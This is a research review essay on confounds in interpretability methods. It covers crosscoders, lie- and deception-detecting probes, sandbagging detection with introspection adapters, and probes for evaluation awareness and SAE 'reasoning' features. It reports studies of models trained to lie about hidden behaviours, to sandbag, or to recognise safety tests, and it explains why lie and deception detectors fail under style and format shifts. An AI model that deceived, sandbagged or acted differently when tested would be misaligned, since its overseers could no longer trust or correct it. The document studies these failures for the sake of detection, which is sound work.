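Some researchers use a crosscoder to look for features that exist only in the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for two models, with one direction per model for each feature. If a feature's direction is long in the fine-tuned model and has almost no length in the original, researchers treat the feature as specific to the fine-tuned model.

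In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo tested whether such features explain what a model has learned. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on maths by reinforcement learning. The features specific to one version reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with a different random seed. But ablating these features had no detectable effect specific to the maths task, compared with a random ablation of matched size.

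The ablation test used 100 paired examples, so it could have missed a modest effect. If each example is scored right or wrong, and the two ablations give different results on one example in five, 100 pairs would reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or larger. The result is weak evidence that the features do nothing, but it does show that features can be stable across seeds without having a large effect.

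Fujisawa and Kondo then ran two controls in which both sides of the crosscoder received activations from the original model. When the two sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders produced a feature specific to one side. When each side received activations from a different half of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, and these were about as stable across seeds as those in the real comparison. None of them could be specific to a fine-tuned version, because only the original model was used. The features reflected a systematic difference between the two sets of activations, and they were stable because that difference was the same in every run.

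In the real comparison, both models processed the same texts, which is probably why far fewer features appeared. Fujisawa and Kondo consider the remaining features consistent with a general drift in activations between the two models. Features specific to a fine-tuned model can still matter. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues) reports a small set of features specific to reinforcement learning that causally mediate tool calling in Qwen2.5-3B. A researcher cannot tell from the crosscoder alone whether model-specific features reflect general drift or causally mediate a behavior.

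### Prompted and trained lying

When honest and deceptive answers come from the same model, a detector can't use model identity to tell them apart, but its accuracy may still depend on how that model came to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares models that lie because a prompt tells them to with models that lie because of their training.

For the first group, they used 31 open-weight models and trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. For the second, they fine-tuned Qwen models into 13 versions, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies. One version assumes that the user is female and chooses French word endings accordingly, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked. The same model gave honest answers to control questions about the user's age or hair colour.

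The researchers tested three detectors that need training:

- The Apollo probe reads the activations on the model's answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the original one.

They trained each detector separately for every model, so none of the results below come from applying one model's probe to another model. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, and 0.5 is chance. The first two columns of results give medians, with AUROC in brackets.

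| Detector | Prompted lying about trivia | Trained lying | Prompted lying about gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) | near chance |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.85 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) | near chance |

All three detectors did much worse on trained lying. Part of the drop probably comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was still 0.75. The probe often scored lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

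The fine-tuned models also told a different kind of lie, denying a belief about the user rather than answering a trivia question wrongly, so the drop alone does not show that training makes lies harder to detect. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted models without fine-tuning to keep the user's gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were again near chance, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

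A fourth detector, a language model that reads the whole transcript including the reasoning, reached 0.82 on trained lying. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the model's hidden belief, and the detector could read that reasoning. They filtered the responses this way to be sure that the models were lying rather than mistaken.

### What a missing comparison model costs

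In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a promising result that is hard to interpret without a benign model for comparison. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has learned. The researchers trained one adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, including some sandbaggers. They then applied it to two sandbagging models from an earlier UK AI Security Institute exercise, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably.

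With the adapter, the two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other hidden misbehaviours. The details were mostly wrong. The models often said they answered badly unless the user gave a password, which was how the sandbaggers in the adapter's training data behaved.

The adapter may have detected sandbagging and described it in the only terms it had learned. Alternatively, the two models may resemble the sandbaggers in the training data in some other way, such as response style or training method. Shenoy and colleagues list this confound. They also note that they had no benign models based on Llama 70B to use as a control, and that their false-positive rate comes from a limited set of models.

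Testing benign models fine-tuned in the same way as the two sandbaggers would help show whether the adapter is detecting the training method. It probably is if about a third of their responses also include claims of sandbagging, but this is less plausible if far fewer do. One benign model would not be enough, since models vary for other reasons. Even with five comparable benign models, the two sandbaggers would have the two highest rates of such claims by chance in 1 case out of 21 if sandbagging made no difference.

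## What happens when the confound is the prompt format or the source dataset?

Comparing a model only with itself removes the model's identity as a confound, but the prompts can introduce another. Researchers often take examples of a property from one dataset and counterexamples from another, and datasets differ in layout, length, subject and wording. A probe trained on such data may learn any of these differences instead of the property.

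This problem recurs in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than with real users. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes trained to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also work on real-world prompts of both kinds, which suggests that the model represents the distinction internally. But many test prompts are multiple-choice questions or short word problems, whereas users write more freely, so a probe could do well just by recognising the format.

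### Separating context from format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the context and format of prompts separately. Context is whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use (deployment), and format is whether it is laid out as a benchmark question or written as free text. Crossing them gives four groups of prompts. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the free-text deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. For free-text evaluation prompts, Devbunova used the opening turns of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

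Devbunova trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's last-token activations. Devbunova also trained a "paired" probe on all four groups, so that both formats appeared under both labels. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
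|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their format rather than their context. It labeled almost all of the rewritten user messages as evaluation, and none of the casual evaluation prompts.

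Devbunova also ruled out two simpler explanations, length and tone. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113, so Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts on each side with nearly the same distribution of lengths, so length could do little to help the standard probe tell them apart. Benchmark questions are also more formal than chat, but when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone and kept them as free text, the probe classified about 0 per cent of them as evaluation.

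When some of the early benchmark rewrites contained answers by mistake, the probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to about 94 per cent, so the leaked answers had made the effect look smaller than it was.

One could object that a user's message rewritten as a question with four options does look like a test. Devbunova labels each prompt by where it came from, which may not be what a sensible reader would infer from the text. So the 94.5 per cent figure isn't evidence that the model has no concept of evaluation, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it is. But it does mean that a standard probe's high accuracy on benchmark and chat data is poor evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to layout.

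### Corpus and context still coincide

The paired probe seems to have learned the context, but it may have learned the source dataset instead. Both groups of deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, and both groups of evaluation prompts come from other corpora. A probe that recognised the topics ShareGPT users ask about, in either format, could produce every figure in the last column of the table. Testing on held-out prompts from the same corpora does not rule this out, because the held-out deployment prompts also come from ShareGPT.

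The probe could also have used easier cues within each format. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of the benchmark-format deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts, so the probe could have used authorship, as the lie detectors in the previous section did. The MuTual turns are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, since Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's training data. The opening line of a dialogue, without the test question that follows it, contains little to mark it as part of an evaluation. A probe that identifies such lines 100 per cent of the time has more likely learned to recognise MuTual than evaluations. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation.

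The only prompts from other corpora were 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. These are test prompts too, but both probes classified all of them as deployment. A harmful request in a benchmark can look just like one from a real user, so the model may have had no cue that these were tests. Still, the paired probe has not yet succeeded on any corpus outside its training data.

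### What survives in later work on evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test open models directly, by asking them whether each prompt came from an evaluation. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and one model scored 0.329, well below chance. The chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had scored 0.676 and 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but scored about 0.5 on Devbunova's prompts, because they classified nearly all prompts in benchmark format as evaluations. These models seem to judge by layout, so a probe that tracks layout may predict their answers accurately even though it is a poor guide to whether they are being tested.

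Nayan and colleagues also applied probes to the same prompts in ten Gemma models, using directions taken from a separate set of contrasting prompts. AUROC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, but taking the maximum over dozens of layers inflates the result, and the average over all layers was about 0.51. Some signal may remain, but changing the probe does not remove the confound between corpus and context in these prompts.

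Their exploratory analysis of an SAE for Gemma 3 1B shows how a confound enters a ranking. They ranked dictionary features by the difference in their activation between evaluation and deployment prompts. The table lists the three features that rose most on evaluation prompts, largest increase first, with their mean activations.

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 134 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
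| Evaluation, benchmark | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| Evaluation, casual | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| Deployment, benchmark | 2.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Deployment, benchmark, formal tone | 1.0 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| Deployment, casual | 13.8 | 44.1 | 1.0 |
| Deployment, casual, formal tone | 46.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |

Feature 547 ranks first, but it is nearly inactive on every kind of benchmark prompt, including real benchmark questions. It is strongly active on the MuTual lines, and just as active on ShareGPT messages in a formal tone, so it can't be a feature for evaluation. Feature 15800 is active on the original benchmark questions but not on ShareGPT messages in the same format or on MuTual lines. It seems to respond to something specific to the text of those benchmarks. Feature 134 is the best candidate, since its activation is higher on evaluation prompts in both formats, by 1.6 and 5.2. But the difference between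 formats is at least twice as large, and changing only the tone shifts its activation by about 6 or 7.

Nayan and colleagues rewrote questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which tests what models know about their own circumstances. A trained probe on Gemma 2 9B kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after the rewrites, while the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. They conclude that the rewrites disrupt the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact. However, the rewrites in this comparison added the same fixed text before or after every question, so the probe could still use any difference in wording between the evaluation and deployment questions.

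Another approach derives the direction from matched pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible apart from the context. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) did this with 203 synthetic pairs and tested the directions on SAD questions. Across 11 models, AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the questions and found no sign of it, but did not control for format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs that contrasted phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" with phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, the direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

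Matched pairs make the training data cleaner, but both studies tested the direction on prompts that differ in more than context. That is a concern because *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that surface form largely predicts the labels in the test split used to score evaluation-awareness probes. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score.

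Steering provides some evidence that the directions affect the models' behavior. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models, and three mentioned being tested more often when steered towards the evaluation side. But the pairs contained the word "evaluator", so the direction may have partly prompted the models to talk about evaluators. Without steering, a prompt's position along the direction correlated weakly at best with whether the model mentioned a test (rank correlation below 0.19 in every model).

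Asking models directly whether a transcript comes from an evaluation avoids having to interpret a direction, but the source of the transcripts still affects the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge deployment transcripts written by all six. The share of "evaluation" judgements averaged 0.41 for transcripts by Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini, although none of the transcripts came from an evaluation. The model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variance in the scores. Replacing up to the last nine messages with text from the judging model did not remove the effect.

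After a partial correction for authorship, 12 models distinguished evaluation from deployment with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a test, because it can use any cue to do so, including the layout. It is much weaker evidence that the model has an abstract representation of being tested, which a researcher would need to show before labelling a feature that way.

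### Reasoning modes that were also datasets

A confound with the source dataset cannot be removed when each class comes from exactly one dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case to mirror common practice. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning mode with 100 per cent accuracy.

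A probe trained to identify the dataset necessarily reached 100 per cent accuracy too, because the two sets of labels are identical except for their names. One cue was the number of answer options, which is two for αNLI questions and four for the others. Accuracy was still nearly perfect without αNLI, which Sahoo and colleagues attribute to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject.

Sahoo and colleagues then residualised the activations: they predicted each activation from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, which were the suspected confounds, and kept only the part left over. On these leftover activations, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3 per cent. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

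But the accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model represented. Let hᵢ be the activation on question i. Residualising on the source dataset replaces it with

rᵢ = hᵢ − (mean of h over the dataset that question i comes from)

Adjusting for length and options as well changes the values, but they still average zero within each dataset, apart from a slight effect of the particular regression used. Since each reasoning mode is one dataset, r also averages zero within each mode. Now consider how a logistic probe learns. Starting from zero weights, it predicts a probability of 1/3 for every mode, and the first adjustment to its weights for a given mode is proportional to

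Σ (yᵢ − 1/3) rᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if question i belongs to the mode and 0 otherwise. This sum is zero because r sums to zero over each mode. The zero weights are therefore already the best ones, and the probe can only guess.

The calculation holds whatever the activations contain, so even if Qwen3-14B did represent deduction, induction and abduction separately, residualising on the dataset would erase those differences too. The same problem arises with two models when one always shows a behaviour and the other never does. These data therefore cannot support the claim that the model has distinct reasoning modes, but they do not show that the modes are absent. Testing the claim would require several kinds of reasoning within one dataset, or one kind spread over several datasets.

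Sahoo and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that the modes are absent, both weak. For one, they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode in 42.5 per cent of cases. They call this marginally above chance, but over several hundred questions the difference is well beyond what sampling error would explain. However, the matches may reflect the subject of the questions rather than the mode.

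They also steered the model from one mode's mean activation towards another's. This scored 40.0 per cent on their accuracy measure, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions of the same size. The p-value of 0.286 means that five of the random directions did at least as well. With only 20 random directions, the p-value could not have been lower than 1 in 21, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

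### Deception probes on new datasets

A probe that has learned the format of its training data should fail on data in another format, so testing it on a new dataset is a useful check. Deception probes have been checked this way more than most. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on simple material, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic scenarios of insider trading and sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Format alone is hard to accept as the explanation for these scores, because the test scenarios were so different from the training material.

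Later work on other models has been less favourable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed. When Kumar added several styles to the training data, mean AUROC on styles absent from training recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983. The activations had therefore contained a usable signal, but probes trained on one style had relied on features that did not carry over to others.

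Transfer between different domains of deception also failed. Kumar concludes that this failure has a different, geometric cause: the information about deception is spread over several weak directions. A single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, whereas five or more recovered the signal. The failure remained when Kumar accounted for differences in the best layer for each domain. The model's uncertainty about its next word did not explain it either, since removing that factor lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

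A probe that works across topics may still depend on the prompt format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about two other subjects in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But the prompts shared a template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned its surface structure. A follow-up forum post, *A Deception Probe Result Changed*, tried to remove format differences by replacing every response with a fixed sentence that contained only the selected answer. Transfer improved for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but hardly changed for a Gemma model. The improvement is hard to interpret because the replacement also removed the reasoning that had made some of the responses deceptive.

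A probe could also fail to transfer without having learned any confound, because the datasets may contain different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that choosing the best single probe for all datasets raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure overstates the gain because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, however, probes matched to a known type of deception also often beat the baseline. The comparison supports the format explanation too, since the system prompt used with a probe accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, far more than the training data or the layer.

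Scripted text is another possible confound, because a probe trained on lies the model didn't write may learn features of the script. On its alignment science blog, Anthropic describes an experiment that avoided scripts by eliciting lies from open models in 12 settings. The researchers then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Scripted text therefore can't fully explain why lie detectors do worse on new kinds of lies, although these detectors were fine-tuned models and a linear probe might behave differently.

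In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to isolate the part of a probe that transfers to new datasets. They split the training activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe restricted to a small, well-chosen subset of these components did nearly as well on new datasets as a probe trained on those datasets. The components with the largest weights in the original probe seemed to encode surface features of the training data.

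To choose components without using labels from the new dataset, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts at both extremes of each component and judge whether the component represented deception in a general way. This closed 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and one trained on the new data for insider trading, but only 25 per cent for sandbagging. Format may therefore explain much of the original probe's failure on insider trading, while its failure on sandbagging may owe more to a real difference between kinds of deception.

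How well a probe transfers to a new dataset also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for whether an answer was correct beat a majority-class guess on a Llama model by 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and by 15.2 points on a different dataset. On new datasets, the probes for a Gemma model fell well below the majority-class guess on average, with two sharp drops on one dataset. The probes for a Qwen model, which had barely beaten the guess within a dataset, fell slightly below it.

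## Do features selected for "reasoning" respond to reasoning or to words?

Wording can be a confound even when every response comes from the same model and has the same format. A language model that works through a problem step by step tends to write "wait", "however" or "first, I need to". Several research groups have looked for dictionary features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and have interpreted the top ones as reasoning features. But a feature that responds only to these phrases would rank just as high.

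### Features active around words such as "wait"

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make a detailed case for reasoning features. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned for reasoning, with an SAE of 65,536 features. They first compared the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with reference solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words. Each feature then received a score:

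ReasonScore = s_near · H^0.7 − s_far

Here s_near is the feature's share of all features' mean activation within a few tokens of the ten words, and s_far is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature's activation near the words is spread across the ten, from 0 if it is all near one word to 1 if it is equal across all ten.

The researchers kept the 200 features with the highest scores, read the texts that activated each one, and judged that 46 of them matched moments of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500 (a set of maths problems) and selected the nine with the best accuracy, plus one that shortened the reasoning. They then tested these ten more fully, adding AIME 2024 (a maths competition) and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). They report consistent improvements for seven of the ten. The table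 shows the results they list, with accuracy measured by majority vote over four responses.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12,800 |
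| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 46691 (reflection) | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 (shorter reasoning) | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

Six features improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. Most of them also lengthened the reasoning, but feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME with slightly shorter reasoning, so extra length can't explain that gain. The size of the gains is uncertain, partly because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Feature 61104 raised the number solved from 16 to 20, a difference of four problems. The researchers had chosen nine of the features for their accuracy on MATH-500, which probably inflates the gains there, though not on the other two benchmarks. All the features were also compared with the same unsteered run, so if that run was unlucky, every feature would look better than it is.

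Galichin and colleagues also asked when the 46 features appear. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued its training with reasoning text, with the reasoning model, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a direction closely aligned with it. None of the 46 was present after training on the reasoning model with ordinary text, and only 4 per cent were present after training on the original model with reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51 or 60 per cent were present, depending on the order of training.

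This is evidence against the simplest lexical explanation, because the original model read the same reasoning text, so a feature for the word "wait" in any context should have appeared there too. However, the researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning may have rotated the direction that represents a word, in which case the comparison would miss the match.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms". The score alone can't provide this evidence, because any activity near the chosen words raises it, whatever the cause. The case for reasoning features depends on the steering experiments and the comparison between models.

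### Injecting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested the interpretation in 22 configurations that varied the model, layer, dataset and ranking score. Their reasoning text came from either s1K-1.1 (maths problems with written reasoning) or a collection of reasoning on general questions. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large general corpus. They cut every text to 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation, and in most configurations kept the top 100 features by Cohen's d.

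The two classes came from different datasets, so subject and format could also have affected the ranking. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both reasoning datasets, but for the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both.

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria. It must be reliably active on reasoning about many subjects and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning. And its activation must remain stable when the reasoning is reworded.

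Token injection tests the second criterion. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Suppose a feature is most active on "wait", "let" and "so". Adding them to the start of "Paris is the capital of France" gives "Wait let so Paris is the capital of France", which contains no more reasoning than the original sentence. If the feature's activation rises sharply, the words alone were enough to raise it.

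The researchers compared 500 texts with and without the added tokens, tried eight ways of inserting them, and classified each feature by its largest effect. The table combines their 14 main configurations, which include 1,400 candidate features in total, some repeated across datasets.

| Class | Effect of injection (Cohen's d) | Share of candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
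| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Injection therefore triggered 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates, depending on the configuration. The share was as low as 43 per cent in the older Gemma 2 models and as high as 96 per cent with a different ranking score.

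Injected tokens often had as large an effect as real reasoning. In Gemma 3 4B, injecting tokens from the maths reasoning shifted the candidates by an average d of 1.40 to 1.47, whereas the difference between reasoning and ordinary text averaged about 0.9. The evidence is weaker in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, where injection triggered the fewest candidates. Mean activation there rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for most of the rise in the mean.

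Keeping the best of eight insertion methods slightly favours a positive result. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so fewer than 1 per cent of features would exceed 0.2 by chance alone. Ma and colleagues describe no control with random tokens, which is a more serious gap. Any three out-of-place tokens might disturb some features, and this could account for part of the "weakly token-driven" class.

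*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that reasoning features in different model families are most active on many of the same words. This fits a lexical explanation, but models that reason in similar ways would probably also use similar words.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each configuration. Gemini read the texts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text that fitted the hypothesis, and reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning. An ordinary text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation was below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping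 early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. For example, feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B was active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but not on a paraphrased arithmetic problem that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". It seems to detect the phrase "First, I need to". Token injection had classified the feature as context-dependent, probably because no insertion reproduced the whole phrase. Injection can therefore underestimate how much a feature depends on wording.

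Other counterexamples are less convincing. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet one of their non-reasoning texts begins "First, I need to hide before the guards come back" and continues with a plan to escape through a ventilation shaft. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they should preserve. One replaces a plan for answering a question with a statement that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants.

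The test is also hard to pass. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, so it could make 50 attempts at a false positive and 50 at a false negative for a single feature. Ma and colleagues don't report running the procedure on features with a well-established meaning, such as one for a particular landmark, so it is unclear how often a good feature would also fail.

### Why sparsity may favour a cue

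Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might learn features for cues such as "wait" rather than for reasoning. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to another. It varies randomly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets its size. Given h, the SAE chooses feature strengths z that minimise

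‖h − Σ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The best solution moves every strength towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2, as long as a is larger than λ/2. The varying part has only a little strength in each of its many directions, so the penalty removes most of it. The theorem limits how much can remain on average:

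E[z₂² + … + z_k²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5, and the varying part covers 100 directions. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75. The typical strength in each of the other directions is 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. This makes u 2.5 and the bound 0.014, so at most 1.4 per cent of the varying part's squared size remains, although it started out as large as the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty.

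The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- The dictionary already contains the right directions, and they are all at right angles. A real SAE has to learn its directions and usually has many more of them than the activation has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles.
- The cue has the same strength in every reasoning text.
- The rest of the activation is normally distributed, with equal and independent variation in every direction.
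- The SAE finds the best possible strengths for each activation, whereas a real encoder only approximates them.

The most important assumption is that the cue occupies one dimension and the reasoning occupies many. The proof doesn't require the cue to be a word. If a model had one stable direction for changing its mind, however it expressed the change, the same argument would predict that an SAE keeps that direction. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but whether reasoning varies over that many dimensions has to be tested empirically.

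### What sensitivity to words leaves open

Token injection shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but it doesn't rule out that the feature also responds to reasoning or plays a part in it. The paraphrases give some evidence that many of these features don't activate on reasoning that lacks the usual wording. Such a feature could still affect how the model reasons when that wording appears.

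Ma and colleagues' steering experiment does little to settle whether these features respond to reasoning or to words, because they steered Gemma 3 12B with only its top three features, one at a time and at a single strength.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering with two of the features lowered accuracy on GPQA by 18 and 24 points, though Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal in their abstract. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the steering probably often prevented the model from giving a valid answer. Steering too strongly along any direction could do this, whether or not the direction represents reasoning.

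These results also don't refute the steering gains that Galichin and colleagues found. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE in two configurations, where injection triggered 77 and 59 per cent of the candidates. But they ranked its features by Cohen's d and don't report testing the 46 features.

They do suggest another explanation for such gains, citing work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who raised a model's accuracy on competition maths by inserting "wait" in place of the token that ends its reasoning. The model's output becomes part of its input, so writing "wait" can lead it to check its work. A feature that only makes the model more likely to write such words could therefore improve its answers without representing reflection. Steering with the feature while preventing the model from writing those words would be one way to test this.

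Features found through words can still be useful for controlling a model's reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely, which rules out over 99 per cent of the dictionary. It then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the strategy. Steering with them redirected models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

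Single-feature tests can also miss effects that depend on several features together. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features in another DeepSeek reasoning model. This disrupted the formatting of the model's answers and, when it was reasoning at length, made its text longer but less informative. The paper interprets this as a sign that reasoning depends on coordinated features rather than on a separate module.

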